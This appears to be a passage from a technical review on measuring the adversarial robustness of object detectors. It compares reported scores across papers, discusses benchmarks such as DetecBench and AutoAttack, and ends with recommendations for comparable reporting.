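Several other differences between papers affect the scores. Some mostly raise or lower every detector's score, so comparisons within one paper remain valid. Others can change which detector scores highest.

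| Difference | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Zhang and Wang and Chen and colleagues keep these layers in SSD, and Dong and colleagues leave them out | Shifts scores |
| Input size | Li and colleagues give SSD images of 300 by 300 pixels and Faster R-CNN images of 1000 by 600 | Shifts scores |
| Data split | Zhang and Wang use the 2014 edition of COCO, and Chen and colleagues the 2017 edition | Shifts scores, probably slightly |
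| Starting weights | Zhang and Wang start from random weights, and Dong and colleagues from a model trained on clean images | Can reverse a ranking |
| IoU metric | Li and colleagues report both AP50 and COCO AP on COCO | Can reverse a ranking |
| Budget | Most papers use 8, and Li and colleagues use 4 on COCO | Can reverse a ranking |

Dong and colleagues left out batch normalisation because earlier research had found that it makes networks easier to attack. Their standard SSD scored 77.5 on clean images, while Chen and colleagues' standard SSD, which used batch normalisation, scored 75.2. The whole difference can't be attributed to batch normalisation, because the learning rates also differ.

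Input size is hard to separate from the detector's design. In Zhang and Wang's COCO tests, all with a DarkNet-53 backbone and MTD, YOLO used 416-pixel images and scored 24.0 on clean images and 21.5 under RAP. SSD used 300-pixel images and scored 20.9 and 18.8. FSSD, a modified SSD, also used 300-pixel images but scored 23.5 and 20.9, so most of the gap of about three points between YOLO and SSD may come from the design rather than the larger images.

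The data split matters less for these papers. All the MTD results on VOC use the same training and test images. The two editions of COCO each divide the same collection into roughly 120,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing.

A shift in scores is harmless if it applies to every detector in the comparison, but it can reverse a ranking when a table mixes results from different papers. In the VOC table of Dong and colleagues, MTD beats CWAT under A_cls by 29.1 to 22.4. Both teams that tested the two methods side by side found CWAT slightly ahead, by 22.4 to 22.1 and 21.0 to 19.6.

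Changing the IoU metric can reverse the ranking of the same detectors on the same images under the same attack. These are the COCO scores of three detectors that Li and colleagues trained from adversarially pre-trained backbones.

| Detector | Clean AP50 | Clean COCO AP | A_cls AP50 | A_cls COCO AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 14.8 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 30.5 | 25.2 | 15.5 |
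| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 16.8 |

On clean images, Faster R-CNN ranks first of the three detectors by AP50 and last by COCO AP. It finds objects well but places its boxes less precisely than the other two, which lowers its score at the stricter thresholds in COCO AP. Under A_cls, it is slightly ahead of FCOS by AP50 and slightly behind by COCO AP.

Starting weights can also change which optimiser works better. When Li and colleagues trained their Faster R-CNN from an ordinary ImageNet backbone, AdamW gave a higher clean score than SGD, but SGD did better when they started from a complete detector already trained on VOC. Testing only one of these starting points would have led to the wrong choice of optimiser for the other.

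Some defences can't start from ordinary pre-trained weights. LipSSD, which limits how strongly most of its layers can amplify a perturbation, needs weights of a special form. Lébé and colleagues explain that being unable to use pre-trained weights may lower its clean accuracy. Comparing LipSSD with a pre-trained SSD therefore measures the combined effect of the limits and the lack of pre-training.

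Budget has the most obvious effect on rankings, because any standard detector beats its adversarially trained counterpart if the budget is small enough. On clean images, Zhang and Wang's standard SSD scores 72.1 mAP and MTD scores 48.0. The standard SSD falls to about 4 mAP at a budget of 2, while MTD still scores 29.1 at a budget of 8, so the order must reverse somewhere below 2. The order of two adversarially trained detectors can probably reverse too, if one trained on much smaller perturbations. That detector would keep more of its clean accuracy and do better under weak attacks, but the other would do better as the budget grows.

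## What would make results comparable, and how far have shared benchmarks got?

The most direct way to make results comparable is for one team to run the same attacks on every detector. Li and colleagues did this for several defences, but on only two detector designs. DetecBench, a public benchmark from 2025, covers 61 detectors, but none of them is adversarially trained, so it can't show how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Image classifiers have a standard attack and a public leaderboard, but neither transfers easily to detectors.

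### A common test for several defences

Li and colleagues ran the same three 20-step PGD attacks, with a step size of a quarter of the budget, on every detector they tested. On VOC, all the detectors also had the same training and test images.

The table gives AP50 on clean images and the lowest AP50 under the three attacks. "Recipe" means the team's training recipe, which starts from an adversarially pre-trained backbone.

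| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, lowest | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.3 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 20.4 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Plain adversarial, recipe | 58.2 | 24.7 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| MTD, recipe | 58.3 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 30.8 |
| CWAT, recipe | 57.4 | 26.1 | 69.0 | 32.2 |

With the same detector and starting point, the three training methods differ by at most 1.4 points in their lowest score, while the recipe adds 4.4 to 13.2 points.

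This test has limits too. It uses one budget on VOC, and all three attacks take the same kind of steps. The step size that does the most damage to one detector may not do the most damage to another. Li and colleagues also designed the recipe that performs best, although their code and weights are public, so others can check the result.

The 2024 survey by Liang and colleagues is much broader. It compares published methods on standard datasets for four problems: unfamiliar conditions such as fog, unfamiliar object classes, malicious data, and learning new classes without forgetting old ones. It describes both fog and malicious data as a mismatch between training and test images. However, the same foggy images can be used to test every detector, while a white-box attacker computes new images for each one, so comparing defences requires running new attacks on every detector.

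Some recent comparisons, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues, deal with physical attacks, so their scores aren't comparable with robust mAP under a pixel budget.

### DetecBench

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* introduces two tools, one for segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and one for detection. DetecBench builds on mmdetection, a software library of many detectors. It stores the results of 4,087 evaluations, on designs ranging from Faster R-CNN to recent Transformer-based detectors, so users can look up an evaluation instead of repeating it.

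DetecBench tests detectors against FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks, with a budget of 8 and up to 20 steps for BIM and PGD. BIM works like PGD but always starts from the clean image. DetecBench also tests detectors on images with natural corruptions such as blur and snow.

All the detectors DetecBench lists are standard models. The paper cites RobustDet and FROD but tests neither, and the adversarially trained models it mentions being evaluated are segmentation models. DetecBench could still provide the baseline for measuring how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy if someone ran adversarially trained versions of the same detectors through the same code. That would work better on COCO than on VOC, where the team found only two trained detectors and reports their scores only on clean and corrupted images.

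Each attack raises one overall loss, so the results don't separate attacks on classification from attacks on box position. The team preferred general-purpose attacks because they work on every detector design without changes, and argues that a weaker attack is acceptable because the benchmark measures relative performance.

The paper's own segmentation results cast doubt on this argument, because they show that a weak attack can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than the others under 20-step PGD. When the team attacked it with 40 steps and a budget of 2, its score fell to 0.35% mean IoU (the average overlap between predicted and true regions), while another model, SegFormer, kept 3.8%. The team concluded that Mask2Former was merely harder to attack.

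More specialised attacks can also do more damage. One adversarially trained segmentation model scored 26.9% under BIM but 23.0% under CosPGD, an attack designed for tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. The DetecBench team plans to explore attacks designed for detectors.

Some of the written findings are inconsistent. One passage lists the detector MM Grounding DINO among those that hold up well under attack, while another says the team lacked the computing power to attack it. It is safer to check the stored results before citing a particular detector's robustness.

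### Why detectors don't simply use AutoAttack

For classifiers, the RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. RobustBench tests every model with the same attacks at the same perturbation budget, so different teams' scores are comparable. It also collects trained models so that others can retest them.

AutoAttack would be slow on detectors, judging by tests on classifiers. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) count each forward or backward pass through a model as one query, and AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image in their tests. The three attacks of Li and colleagues together need about 120, because each runs for 20 steps with two passes per step. On the 4,952 VOC test images, AutoAttack would take up to about 37 million passes, compared with about 0.6 million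 for the three attacks. Detectors also tend to use larger images than classifiers, which makes each pass slower.

AutoAttack saves time by dropping an image as soon as one attack fools the classifier. Detection has no such clear stopping point. If one attack makes a detector miss two of the five objects in an image, another attack might make it miss the other three.

The classification-specific parts are harder to fix. One of AutoAttack's losses compares the score of the correct class with the scores of the strongest wrong classes, which assumes that each image has one correct class. Adapting this loss to detectors would require choosing which boxes to include and how to treat background, as well as adding a separate term for box position.

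Segmentation is an easier case than detection because every pixel has one correct class, and researchers have built an ensemble of attacks for it. A stronger standard matters because weaker attacks can overstate robustness. One robust segmentation model scored 43.7% mean IoU under a ten-step attack but only 34.6% under the ensemble, which ran for 100 steps.

APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, should be fairly easy to reuse for detectors. It needs only a loss and a gradient, so a tester could run it on a detector's classification loss, box-regression loss or both. Because APGD adjusts the step size during the attack, testers would not have to choose one by hand, which is the choice that had made RobustDet look robust.

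### Curves of mAP against the budget

Copying RobustBench exactly would also mean relying on a single perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the budget reordered nearly all the classifiers they tested. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, all ten classifiers moved by at least two places. They found only one pair that swapped places above the usual budget, so most of the reordering presumably happened at smaller budgets.

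Lébé and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting AP50 against the perturbation budget. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, they limit the perturbation's Euclidean length, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The standard SSD scored 79.8 on clean images, 27.5 under A_loc at a length of 1 and 7.0 at a length of 3. LipSSD scored 3.0 points lower on clean images, at 76.8, but more than 40 points higher at both budgets, at 70.4 and 48.9.

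The ranking of two robust detectors can also change with the attack budget. Lébé and colleagues also tested a version of LipSSD with looser limits on how much its layers amplify a perturbation. Under an attack that erases objects, this version scored 76.3 at a perturbation length of 1, slightly above the stricter version's 75.9. At larger budgets, the stricter version scored higher under every attack.

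A curve can still mislead if the attack is weak. The main curves for LipSSD use A_loc. On KITTI at a length of 1, the looser version scored 63.8 under A_loc but 53.8 under A_cls, so a curve for A_cls would start to fall sooner. A better curve would show the lowest score from several attacks at each budget.

Such a curve takes more computation because the tester has to repeat the attacks at every budget. A poor attack can also make the curve rise with the budget, which the tester can prevent by reusing the perturbed images from smaller budgets and reporting the lowest mAP found so far.

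Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the area under the curve depends on a model's clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare models whose clean accuracy differs. Adversarially trained detectors nearly always have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. The area would combine that loss with their gain in robustness, and readers need to see the two separately.

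### Searching for the smallest perturbation

For classifiers, there is a cheaper way to get a whole curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. If $d_i$ is the size of that perturbation for image $i$, the accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[d_i>\epsilon]$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and the smallest successful perturbations are 1, 3, 6 and 10. Its accuracy is 75% at a budget of 2, 50% at 4 and 25% at 8. One search per image gives the score at every budget.

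Combining attacks is also simple, because the tester can keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 attacks on nine networks by measuring how close each one comes to this combined result.

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from such attacks, dividing a fixed number of queries among the attacks according to how much each improved the result. They then tested the ensembles on 13 classifiers not used to build them. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 when the perturbation limit applied to each pixel, and on 12 when it applied to the perturbation's Euclidean length.

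These results are encouraging, but they measure the ensemble against the best perturbations found by the same pool of attacks. If every attack in the pool misses a weakness, the ensemble can score almost perfectly and still overstate robustness. Because AutoAttack doesn't search for minimum perturbations, Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate its curve from ten budgets. Several researchers worked on both this paper and AttackBench, so the two are not fully independent.

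To use this method on detectors, testers would first have to decide what counts as a successful attack, because AP doesn't give a yes-or-no result for each image. Suppose an image shows a dog, a person and a bus, and the detector starts to miss them at attack budgets of 1, 3 and 6 respectively. The minimum budget for the image is 1 if hiding any object counts as success, and 6 if the attack must hide them all.

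Testers could instead record the size of the smallest perturbation that hides each object, then plot the share of objects that the detector still finds at each perturbation budget. That would be easy to understand, but it would ignore false boxes. The perturbations that hide two objects in the same image may also be incompatible. To measure AP, a tester must choose one perturbation per image at each budget, run the detector on the whole test set and rank all the boxes together. A minimum-norm search could help choose the perturbations, but the tester would still have to run the detector and rank the boxes.

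### Certified AP

A certified AP is a guaranteed lower bound on a detector's AP against every perturbation within the budget, while a measured robust mAP is only an upper bound on the worst case. Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues applied to object detection in 2020, runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can't move the median outside the range between the quantiles $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the outputs before the perturbation, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\epsilon=\sigma$, the range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile. A detection counts towards certified AP only if it would still be correct everywhere in its guaranteed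 range. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not the original one, and covers only small perturbations. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is already heavy noise, a perturbation of length 0.25 spread evenly over a 300-by-300 image changes each value by only about an eighth of a level out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a length of about 16, or 65 times $\sigma$, and the guaranteed range then covers practically every possible output.

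### What a comparable report must state

The failures documented so far suggest what a paper should report about a robust detector:

- The test images and the version of AP. On LARD, a dataset of airport runways, Lébé and colleagues measured clean AP50 on about 52,000 images but robust AP50 on only 1,000 of them, so part of the difference could come from the choice of images.
- The budget, with its norm and pixel scale, and preferably results at several budgets. An example configuration for SemSegBench sets the budget to 8 and the step size to 0.01, which are on different scales. If both were on the 0 to 255 scale, 20 steps could change a pixel value by only 0.2.
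- The number of steps, the step size and the starting point. RobustDet's apparent robustness vanished under smaller steps.
- The score under each attack, including the lowest. MTD looked far more robust under RAP than under DAG.
- An undefended detector's score under the same attacks. One version of DAG barely harmed a standard SSD.
- The code for the attack. Cinà and colleagues found that APGD scored 90.9% on their measure of attack quality with one software library and 26% with another.
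- The clean score of a standard detector that the same team trained with the same design. A borrowed baseline added 5.4 points to MTD's apparent clean cost on VOC.
- The training budget, starting weights and length of training. Two papers' clean scores for an SSD with plain adversarial training differ by 16.1 points.
- The trained weights. Three teams each tested their own MTD detector, so differences in training and in the attack are hard to separate.

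Li and colleagues' results for a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC with their recipe meet most of these requirements. Li and colleagues report AP50 on all 4,952 test images, without an attack and under each of the three attacks. They give the budget, number of steps and step size, and their code and weights are public. The same attacks reduced the AP50 of their standard Faster R-CNN to 0.2 or less, so the attacks are strong enough to defeat an undefended detector.

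These scores cover only one attack budget and one IoU threshold, and the description of the attack settings doesn't mention random starting points or restarts. The 10.7-point loss in clean accuracy reflects the whole training recipe, including the robust backbone, because the standard detector has an ordinary one. Isolating the effect of adversarial fine-tuning would require another detector that has the robust backbone but is trained only on clean VOC images. The other gaps are easier to fill, because anyone can download the weights and test them at more budgets, at stricter IoU thresholds and from several starting points.
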